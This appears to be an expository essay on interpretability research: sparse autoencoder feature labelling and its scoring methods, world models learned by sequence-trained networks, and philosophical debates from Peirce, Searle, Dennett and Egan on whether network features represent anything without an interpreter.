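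A model trained on random walks through a city was scored on whether it treated routes to the same place alike. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when the test covered longer continuations. How accurate the network's map appears to be therefore depends on the length of the continuations tested.

They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, the network that learned a board game from lists of moves. One version had trained on artificial games and the other on championship games. When the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the version trained on artificial games still made almost no illegal moves, while the other failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so the championship games probably contained few of the positions that these replacements lead to.

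Networks trained on sequences can learn the state of the world behind those sequences. One of these two did, by every measure in the study, but we couldn't have inferred this from its success on ordinary games alone.

### Orbits without forces

In 2025, Vafa and other researchers tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict very well where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to give the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had been using Newton's law of gravity should have learned this easily. But the forces it gave didn't follow the law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one set of solar systems to another.

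It may seem incredible that one could predict orbits without forces, but for circular orbits it is easy. If a planet moves around the sun at constant speed and turns through an angle θ at each step, its positions satisfy

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

with the sun at (0, 0). For θ = 60°, 2 cos θ is 1. A planet that was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). One can work out θ from the last two positions, so this rule predicts every circular orbit exactly and never mentions mass or force. Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, but the same point applies. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

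The failure shows that whatever the network used to predict orbits wasn't readily available for a closely related task. The network may still have contained something like Newton's law that it didn't learn to use during the further training, just as a linear probe can miss information that a layer holds in another form.

The network may still have understood something. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to its target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep-learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding tends to fall short of the scientific ideal because its terms don't match those of the target and it unifies different cases only weakly. The rule for circular orbits falls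 short in this way, since it captures a real regularity about planets but not the one that also explains why apples fall.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared networks that produce the same output in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, such as a skull. The results looked almost identical to the originals.

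They then changed one weight at a time. In the network from Picbreeder, some weights controlled meaningful parts of the picture, such as whether the skull's mouth was open or closed. In the trained networks, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers call the trained networks' organisation *fractured* and *entangled*, and suspect that it is common in large networks too.

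Two networks can draw identical pictures of a face that is symmetrical about the line x = 0 but compute them differently. One could compute the distance |x| from that line and use it to draw both eyes at once, while the other could draw each eye separately. Changing the size of an eye in the first network changes both eyes, but in the second it changes only one. Nothing in the second network corresponds to the symmetry of the face.

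This is a clear example of equal success with very different internal structure, but it is not quite a counterexample to the no-miracles argument. That argument is about new predictions, and these networks make hardly any, because almost every output they are used to produce is already part of the picture they learned. We can't assume that language models, which have to process new texts, are organised in the same way. The taxi and orbit models are better evidence because they succeeded on new cases. But all of these were small networks trained for one narrow purpose. They show that P(S | not T) can be high, but they don't show how high it is for the large models now in use.

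### Successes that a shortcut would not share

The evidence is stronger when a network succeeds at something that it would probably have failed at without the structure in question. We can put this in terms of odds:

odds of T after the success = odds of T before × P(S | T) / P(S | not T)

Suppose we have a second mushroom classifier and don't know whether it relies on cap colour or on some other sign of poison. Either way, it would classify 90% of the original photographs correctly. However many more of these photographs we test it on, the fraction on the right stays at 1, and we learn nothing about which sign it relies on.

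Now suppose we test it on 20 photographs from a region where red mushrooms are no more often poisonous than others, and it gets at least 18 right. If it relies on colour, its accuracy there is 50%, and the probability of doing so well is about 0.0002. If it relies on a sign that still works 90% of the time, the probability is about 0.68, which is more than 3,000 times as high. Even if we had started with only a 1% probability that it used something other than colour, we should now raise that to about 97%. We learn more from these 20 well-chosen photographs than we would from a million from the original collection. The result also largely answers Howson, because a low starting probability matters much less when the test is this good.

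Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish new data that researchers just hadn't collected yet from cases they would look at only to try to refute the explanation. The photographs from the new region are of the second kind, and so are detours, since they put a network in situations it wouldn't have reached by following its usual predictions. There is no particular reason to expect a network that has merely learned which sequences are common to do well there.

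Success at a new task can be even stronger evidence, because a shortcut that works for one task will often be useless for another. But a network may learn the new task from scratch during the extra training it gets for that task. Researchers can check this by giving the same training to a network with random weights. If the original network needs far fewer examples, it had probably already learned something useful for the task. Failure at a new task is harder to interpret, as the orbit study shows.

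Such a test can help decide only between explanations that predict different results. The 20 photographs are evidence against cap colour, but not against another visible sign that goes with poison in both regions, such as gill shape.

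## How people and language models label features

Researchers can test whether a feature responds to a mushroom's cap colour or its gill shape only after somebody has thought of both possibilities. For a few features, a person can come up with possibilities by looking at what activates each one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have millions of latents, so researchers now usually have language models write a short description, or label, for each one and grade the labels.

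### From examples to a graded label

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record the feature's activations.
2. Pick out the passages that activate it most strongly, often with some weaker or random ones for contrast.
3. Ask a person or a language model what the activating passages have in common.
4. Give the answer, without those passages, to a scoring model and ask it to predict the feature's activations on new passages.
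5. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

*Group-SAE* (2024), for example, recorded activations on 10 million tokens. For each feature, it showed 20 passages of 32 tokens each to the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ten of the passages activated the feature and ten were random. The same model then did the scoring.

There are three common ways to score a label. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the scoring model predicts how strong each activation will be, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 for these predictions. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use detection scoring, in which the model only predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model receives passages with some words marked and checks whether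 those words fit the label. In one example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, so the model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

Some researchers report the share of correct answers, and others report the AUC, the probability that the scoring model rates a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both if half the examples are activating.

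### How good the labels are

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every latent of two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each. They tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The average detection score was 0.72. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

Scores for neurons depend heavily on the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 neurons from each of several models, with 20 new passages per neuron. Neurons in an ordinary transformer scored 0.565, barely above chance. Neurons in a much wider transformer that allows only a few to be active at once scored 0.866. Those in an equally wide model without that restriction scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the restriction.

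Even a score of 0.87 means less than it seems to, because half the test passages activate the feature, while most features are rarely active in ordinary text. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 87% of activating passages and 87% of the others, and the feature is active on one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would correctly pick out 87 of the 100 that activate the feature, but also 12,987 that don't. Less than 1% of the passages it picked out would activate the feature.

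Scores for feature labels depend partly on the choice of test passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on random fragments of text than on a mixture of random and top-activating ones, although sparse autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives. According to the subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, pipeline choices "dominate" the variance in scores, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

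### Labelling the mushroom feature

The labelling procedure is easy to follow for u, although nobody needs a language model to label it. All 500 red caps activate u equally, so the labeller sees a random sample of them. If she sees ten, there is about a 35% chance that all are poisonous, in which case "poisonous mushroom" would be a reasonable label. If she sees a red mushroom she knows is edible, she will probably write "red cap".

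Over all 1,000 photographs, "red cap" predicts u's activity correctly every time, and "poisonous" predicts it correctly 900 times. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a score of this type, the share of examples on which predicted and actual activity agree. The two labels would score 1.0 and 0.9. On a test with only ten red caps and ten others, "poisonous" has about a 12% chance of a perfect score.

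The score counts every wrong prediction against the label. On the 50 red edible mushrooms, the label "poisonous" predicts that u will be inactive, but u is active. The label may be wrong, or it may be right and u may misrepresent those mushrooms, in which case we should expect the mismatch. The mismatch lowers the score in both cases. Choosing the label with the highest score applies the rule that a feature represents its strongest correlate, with a language model supplying the candidates. It therefore makes misrepresentation just as hard to account for as that rule does.

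### Labels based on a feature's effects

A label can also describe what a feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the usual ones on about 12,000 features from four language models. It used two methods to find a feature's effects. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token, which gives the tokens that the feature promotes most. The second holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description.

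The researchers also tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, they steer the model with the feature and with two other random features, and a judge has to pick the texts that fit the label, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

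Labels based on activating inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs usually did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combinations of both did best overall. In one example, a feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war. Together, these descriptions fit phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

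Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

| How the labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The output label was a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Labels that get higher scores on the usual measures may even be less useful for steering a model. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a measure based on interventions.

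If we hold u at 1, the network outputs "poisonous" for every photograph, so a judge in the output test would match those outputs to the label "poisonous" more readily than to "red cap". Both labels pass the input test, because u has an average activation of 0.9 on poisonous mushrooms and 0.1 on edible ones. So "poisonous" does at least as well on both tests, which reverses the detection result, partly because the input test's pass mark ignores the size of the difference in activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this may oversimplify.

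They hold that a feature's causal role (what activates it and what it does) determines the concept it represents. A combined label for u would be "red caps, which lead the network to answer 'poisonous'". This describes the role completely, but it doesn't settle whether u misrepresents a red edible mushroom. Neander and Papineau could both accept the description and still disagree about that, as they do about the frog. The output label also depends on what the developers called the outputs, so the same test would support the label "red" for an identical network that a second developer trained to detect red caps.

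### Labels that change with the dataset

A labeller can only describe the inputs she has. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature, citing *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021). Suppose someone labels u using a second collection, in which every red cap has white spots and no other cap does. "White-spotted cap" then predicts every activation in that collection. But if only 300 of the 500 red caps in the original collection of 1,000 photographs have spots, and no other cap does, the same label is wrong about the 200 photographs of red caps without spots.

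A dataset may contain nothing that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B that had seemed inactive on everything, and constructed new prompts from the features' output labels and the tokens those labels were based on. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from another part of the network. Many of the prompts that worked were just a start marker and one other token. So a feature with no known activating inputs may still respond to something, but such a short prompt is weak evidence that the feature has an interesting meaning.

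Collecting more varied data is the natural remedy. It would soon expose "white-spotted cap", but it would help less with a correlation that holds in all the data the researchers examine.

### Plausible labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they labelled 100 latents and scored the labels by fuzzing.

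In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that words no longer had a consistent encoding. The scores then fell almost to chance. The method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but random weights don't remove the structure already in the text.

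A little algebra gives one possible reason. Suppose a layer receives a vector Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of numbers that are mostly zero. If W is a random matrix, the next vector is

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are non-zero, so an SAE could find them in the output about as well as in the input. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

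Their random networks did differ from the trained ones in the entropy of each latent's total activation over different tokens, which is 0 if the latent is active on only one token. In trained networks this entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. The latents of random networks thus seem mostly to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to label. "The word 'forever'" may be an accurate label for such a latent, even though the network never learned anything about the word.

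Defenders of SAEs can accept these results. Heap and colleagues argue only that high average scores don't show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them. They also mention a 2023 study in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and in their own experiments the gap was clearer for small models. These findings are a reason to run the same labelling procedure on a random network, as one would with a probe.

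### Different features from the same network

If latents correspond to features that the network really has, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make their directions as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 by two measures. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

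Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better labels on average, but some unshared latents also had labels that scored well. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The most similar latent in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and its vague label about characters inside longer words scored 0.56. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first latent was possible.

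The overlap depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with the ReLU function, found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirm that such SAEs are more stable than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, and that longer training also increases the overlap. But *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) still lists instability between runs among the known limits of SAEs.

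Stability also wouldn't show that an SAE finds every concept, because the SAE's design could make it miss the same ones every time. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), each design builds in an assumption about how the network arranges concepts. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. But some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to need two dimensions, while others need only one.

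### The search for basic units

An SAE's size also affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of units as unique, complete and made up of parts that can't be divided further. They compared SAEs of GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added latents improved the smaller SAE's approximation by capturing something it had missed, while others only repeated what it already contained.

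Larger SAEs are more complete, but their latents are often less basic. Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the directions of an SAE's own latents, and a latent for Einstein came apart into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They blame the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network encodes a blue square by adding a direction for "blue" and a direction for "square", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE can reproduce the sum with two latents that each have an activation of 1, at a penalty of

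λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

The SAE could instead use one latent for blue squares, with a direction halfway between those for blue and square. This latent needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE with room for nine latents will therefore tend to learn all nine combinations, even if the network uses only six directions. All nine latents would be easy to label, and the labels would correctly describe what activates them.

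Leask and colleagues still recommend using SAEs, but suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses. This defence is reasonable, since a map of counties and a map of postal districts can both be accurate. But on this view, a well-labelled latent need not be one of the units in which the network computes.

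### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features might let them check, for example, that it would never lie. This plan relies on the idea that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions in activation space, and that each direction has a meaning people can state without referring to the rest of the network. This idea is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks encode many things as directions, but the strong hypothesis is much more doubtful.

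A feature's meaning may not be visible from its inputs, because the feature may matter only inside a computation. For example, a network might compare two lists item by item and have a unit that stores how many items it has compared so far. The unit would be most active at the end of long lists, so a labeller would probably write "long lists", and the label would score well. But the unit is a counter, and nobody could discover this without understanding the comparison procedure. Once we understand the procedure, "number of items compared" is a good label.

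Other features may have no short description. Ordinary concepts don't divide neatly into simple ones, and it isn't clear whether *dog* is simpler than *greyhound* or just a collection of breeds. There is even less reason to expect a network's features to follow the divisions that English makes. A feature might respond to a combination of hundreds of conditions that help predict the next word but have nothing else in common. A list of all the conditions would be closer to a copy of the network's calculation than to a statement of what the feature means.

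There may also be no feature to label. Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly, through the way it works as a whole, without an internal item that stands for it. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched millions of positions, and no single state need contain the reason. His argument rests on a regress. If a program could follow a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it, it would need another rule for applying that statement, and so on, so at some point it must behave correctly without consulting a rule.

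A defender can reply that researchers rarely need the strong hypothesis. They can find a worrying feature as long as some worrying things have their own directions. The hypothesis matters when someone wants to infer that a model can't deceive from a list that has no feature for deception, because a tacit tendency to deceive wouldn't appear on the list.

### Models that put features into words

A more recent approach is to train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that the usual labels describe what the activating texts have in common instead of what the feature itself represents. Their method adds the direction v of an SAE latent to the activations h while a model reads a fixed request for a description:

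h′ = h + α n v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activation vectors at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The researchers freeze the layers up to that point and train the later ones on up to 48,000 directions paired with labels, until the model produces a fitting label for a direction it wasn't trained on.

A judge assessed whether each new description agreed with an existing label. Descriptions from the best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreed in 52%, 81% and 56% of cases on three test sets, compared with 1% to 3% before the special training. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and for late layers.

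When the researchers added two directions at once, the description often combined them. For example, adding the directions of a coffee latent and a latent for love and enthusiasm gave "love of coffee". In another case, the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model answered "forever". The model's answer fits the top-activating examples better, because the strongest activation was always on the word "forever".

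The method still depends on the activating texts, because both the training labels and the test labels came from them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with such labels doesn't establish that a description is correct, and that the model may inherit the labels' errors. If every label in the training data described inputs, a model trained this way should learn to answer "red cap" for a feature like u, whatever u represents.

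Other researchers have models describe the activations that a particular text produces, rather than a fixed direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to do this in 2026. Meng and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, report that models without such training can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but that this ability is unreliable and depends on how the models are asked.

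### Checking the descriptions

Language models can write fluently about almost anything, so a description's fluency is not evidence that it is true. Researchers can score a description like any other label, by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new inputs and the effects of steering. They should also ask the model to describe random directions and random networks. If it describes those just as confidently, its confidence is weak evidence that its descriptions of real features are true.

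A description should also pick out the right feature. The main SAEs in *SAEVerbalizer* have about 262,000 latents, so singling one out takes about 18 bits of information. The trained model gave two latents nearly the same description, "lessons learned" and "lessons", although their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. A stricter test would have a second model reconstruct the direction from the description alone. Success would show that the description carries enough information, but not that its words have their ordinary meaning, because two models trained together could develop a private code.

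Researchers could test how much a description depends on the training labels by training two describing models, one on labels based on inputs and one on labels based on outputs, and giving both the same new direction. If the two descriptions matched, they would be less likely to simply reflect the training labels. For a feature like u, the first model would probably produce "red cap" and the second "poisonous", and each description would pass the test that matches its model's training.

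## Whether a feature can represent without an outside interpreter

Models trained on different kinds of labels would produce different descriptions of u, and some philosophers think that content depends on an interpreter in a similar way. On their view, nothing represents anything until someone interprets it as doing so, so u has no content of its own for a labeller to get right or wrong. Others think that part of the network can act as the interpreter. On several intermediate views, content depends partly on the network and partly on the people who study it.

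### Interpreters as part of representation

Charles Sanders Peirce, one of the founders of semiotics (the study of signs), included the interpreter in his definition of a sign. *A Perfusion of Signs* gives the definition as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* uses the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is its object, and the gardener's understanding that there are moles about is what Peirce called the *interpretant*. Moles would make molehills even if nobody saw them, but for Peirce a molehill signifies moles only if something interprets it. The interpreter can't choose just any object, though. A molehill can signify moles because moles make molehills, and its colour, which depends on the soil, has little to do with it.

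In *Scientific Representation* (2008), Bas van Fraassen holds that things represent only in the sense that people use, make or take them to represent something. This resolves the ambiguity of the feature whose activations matched both four towns and four years, because the activations represent the towns if a researcher uses them to find her way along the road, and the years if she uses them to date events. But nobody used u for anything until researchers noticed it, so on this view u represented nothing before then, even though the network was already sorting mushrooms.

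John Searle argued in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990) that even computation depends on an observer. Physics describes voltages, and a voltage counts as 0 or 1 only because someone interprets it that way. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes AND if we read high as 1 and low as 0, but it computes OR if we swap the labels, because the output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. Searle added that the wall behind him was probably running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program's steps.

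The usual reply to the wall example is that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs, and the wall's molecules wouldn't have followed those steps. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could rule out the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer. The gate supports his view better because both readings cover every possible input. In the mushroom classifier, engineers settled how voltages stand for numbers before anyone trained the network, so a researcher doesn't choose whether u is 1. But the engineers' convention doesn't connect the number 1 with red caps or poison.

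Romain Brette criticizes the idea of a neural code in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes a property when they can work out the property from the neuron's firing. Brette objects that they often rely on details of the experiment that the firing doesn't carry. Suppose a unit's activation equals the redness of a mushroom's cap times the brightness of the light, and a researcher photographs every mushroom under a lamp of brightness 1. She can read an activation of 0.6 as a redness of 0.6. Outdoors, a redness of 0.3 in light twice as bright would produce the same activation. The network's later layers receive the 0.6 but no information about the lamp, so only the researcher can read the activation as redness.

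Whether Brette's argument applies to a given feature depends on what else the network computes. If a second unit tracked brightness, later layers could divide one activation by the other and recover the redness. Researchers can check for such a unit, so the argument is better as a test for particular features than as a proof that no feature represents anything.

### The regress of interpreters

If every representation needs an interpreter, the interpreter's own representations need one too:

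1. A state represents something only if an interpreter takes it to stand for that thing.
2. An interpreter can do this only by being in a further state that represents the thing.
3. So nothing represents anything unless there is an endless series of interpreting states.

Peirce's early theory had this consequence, which did not trouble him. He held that every interpretant is itself a sign and therefore has an interpretant of its own. *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* quotes an 1868 passage in which he says that a thought's meaning lies in what later thoughts may connect it with. By 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had dropped the claim that an endless series of signs comes *before* each sign.

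A network can't supply an endless series of interpretants. The last interpretant inside the mushroom classifier is its output, and the series continues after that only if something outside the network responds. On Peirce's early theory, an output that nobody reads is not a sign. Then u isn't a sign either, because its interpretant would have to be one. The encyclopedia compares this to falling dominoes. This result is strange because u would gain or lose its content depending on whether somebody looked at the screen.

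One can stop the regress by exempting minds from the first premise. Searle did this when he distinguished intrinsic intentionality, the aboutness of conscious thoughts, from the derived intentionality of words and maps. A map needs a reader, but the reader's thoughts don't need another reader. The regress therefore refutes the view that every representation needs an outside interpreter, but not the weaker view that a network's features need one.

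Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that if neural signals needed decoding, something like a little person in the head would have to decode them. But he thinks few people believe this, so Brette is "preaching to the converted". He separates the decoding problem from another, which he illustrates with Searle's Chinese room. Searle could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, because nothing would connect the symbols with the objects they are supposed to be about. On this view, a system without meaning lacks a connection to the world, and adding a reader inside it wouldn't provide one.

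Naturalists, who want to explain content without presupposing it, usually reject the second premise. They replace the interpreter with a consumer, which responds to a state without understanding it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett described dividing a clever little person in the head into a committee of less clever ones, and dividing those again, until each had a job simple enough for a machine.

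### Whether a later layer can be the interpreter

The step that outputs "poisonous" when u is 1 has a job of this kind and doesn't need a representation of poison to do it, so the regress stops there. By 1907 Peirce counted some actions and habits as interpretants, so he might have accepted this step too.

But almost any effect would then count as an interpretation. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) follows William Ramsey in pointing out that skin darkens in the sun without representing the sun. Darker skin affects the cells below by letting less ultraviolet light through, but those cells don't interpret the skin. In a network, nearly every unit affects the next layer. If that were enough for content, nearly every unit would represent something, and "representation" would again have the loose sense that covers any state between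 input and output.

SAE latents raise a further problem, because a later layer can use a layer's activations without using a particular latent. Take a latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two units. A later unit with the weights (0.8, −0.6) gets nothing from this latent, however active it is, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A later unit with the weights (1, 0) gets 0.6 times the latent's activation, but only as part of a sum with the other latents' contributions. The network may therefore have no part that reads the latent by itself, as the researcher does. Researchers can investigate whether a later layer uses a latent by comparing the latent's direction with the weights that follow.

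Even when a later layer clearly responds to a feature, that response may not determine what the feature represents, as the rival readings of u showed. A consumer without understanding stops the regress because it doesn't interpret u as anything in particular.

### Dennett's real patterns

When we take what Dennett called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by attributing to it the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation. He thought that if this works reliably, the system has those beliefs and goals, and that there might be no deeper fact about its insides that could show otherwise.

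This view still limits which patterns count as real. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett held that a pattern is really present in some data if there is a description of the data, possibly with exceptions, that is shorter than a complete list. Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and Dennett saw no need for a fact about which is correct.

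Listing u's activations on the 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the colour of each cap can replace the list with a short rule, but someone who knows only which mushrooms are poisonous needs a rule and a record of 100 exceptions, which takes about 470 bits. Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so by Dennett's condition both patterns are real. They shorten the list by about 1,000 and 530 bits, which are u's mutual information with cap colour and with poison, summed over the photographs. Dennett's condition explains why neither description of u is arbitrary, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

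Dennett defended this result in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) with the example of a vending machine built for American quarters. The machine goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also trigger that state, and we call those cases errors. The owner then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is physically just like a quarter. Once people there have chosen the machine for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, the same state is correct for a quarter-balboa and wrong for an American quarter. During the transition, there may be no definite answer about which coin the state represents. Dennett believed that the same is true of human brains, except that their functions come from natural selection. If so, Searle's intrinsic intentionality doesn't exist, and the fact that a network's content depends on its use is no objection to saying that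 the network represents.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan separates a scientific theory of a system from the commentary that goes with it. The theory specifies the mathematical function that a part of the system computes, the steps it follows to compute it, and the normal conditions under which computing that function helps the organism or machine. The statement that a state represents an edge or a fly belongs to the commentary, which she calls a *gloss*. The gloss makes the theory easier to follow and connects it with the ability that scientists set out to explain.

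Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which cells apply a filter to the pattern of light on the retina. The filter's output changes sign where the brightness changes sharply, which is usually at the edge of an object, so the gloss is "edge". If sharp changes in brightness usually came from shadows instead, the filter would compute the same function, but "shadow" would be a better gloss.

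The theory would describe how the earlier layers use the pixels to set u to 0 or 1, and how the output depends on u. A developer who wants to know why the network confuses some edible mushrooms with poisonous ones would choose the gloss "red cap". Someone explaining to a buyer what the network is good for might choose "poisonous". Both could be good glosses. Only the second implies that u misrepresents the 50 red edible mushrooms, but that difference would not affect the theory.

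Critics think this position is unstable, as Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* If representing something is trivial and depends on the theorist's convenience, Egan seems to agree with those who want to eliminate representation from science. If it is substantial, ordinary realists can add her conditions to their definition of it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo replies in *Content Pragmatism Defended* (2020) that the view avoids both outcomes. Content depends on what scientists want to explain, he argues, but it isn't arbitrary or dispensable, because the system's structure and its relations to its surroundings determine which attributions of content will explain its behaviour. For example, a scientist's interest in the weather wouldn't make "rain" a useful content for u.

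This seems a fair description of how interpretability researchers choose labels, but the view is harder to accept when the label is "lying". A company that wants to reassure customers and an auditor who wants to find faults have different purposes, and a pragmatist needs some way to say that one of their glosses is worse. The pragmatist can at least test what each gloss predicts about the network's activations and outputs, but those predictions may be identical if the glosses differ only as "red cap" and "poisonous" do.

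### Richmond on what the notion is for

Richmond thinks both sides of this dispute ask the wrong question. Philosophers notice that neuroscientists explain things by talking about representations, assume that such explanations work by attributing a special property to the brain, and then try to define the property. He proposes to ask instead what the notion of representation helps scientists do, an approach he calls *methodological nominalism*. It treats the property as irrelevant to understanding the explanations, but doesn't deny that the property exists.

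His answer is that describing things as representations lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. If you found an unknown computer on a beach, you would probably describe its electrical impulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, because you know a lot about logic and could look for circuits with a matching structure. Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, describe a pin that moves in a slot in terms of the moon's uneven motion, which helps them work out what the gears do. In the same way, neuroscientists use relations between things in the environment to model the causal structure of the brain.

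Defining representation as being a good model would fail. Somebody else's hippocampus, the brain region involved in navigation, could be a good model of yours, so everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. Richmond avoids this result because he doesn't say that an object is represented because something models it well.

He still counts himself a realist, since the neurons exist and claims about their causal structure are true or false. He gives the analogy of an ecologist who explains a fall in the number of fish by a loss of trees. That explanation can be true even though biologists have no satisfactory definition of either "fish" or "tree".

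This account gives errors a modest role. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. If scientists want to explain how we usually recognise faces, they can set such cases aside as misrepresentations, much as a mineralogist calls some crystals imperfect. They should include the errors in the model if those errors reveal something about how the brain works. Neuroscientists then don't have to decide whether a perfect fake face really causes a misrepresentation.

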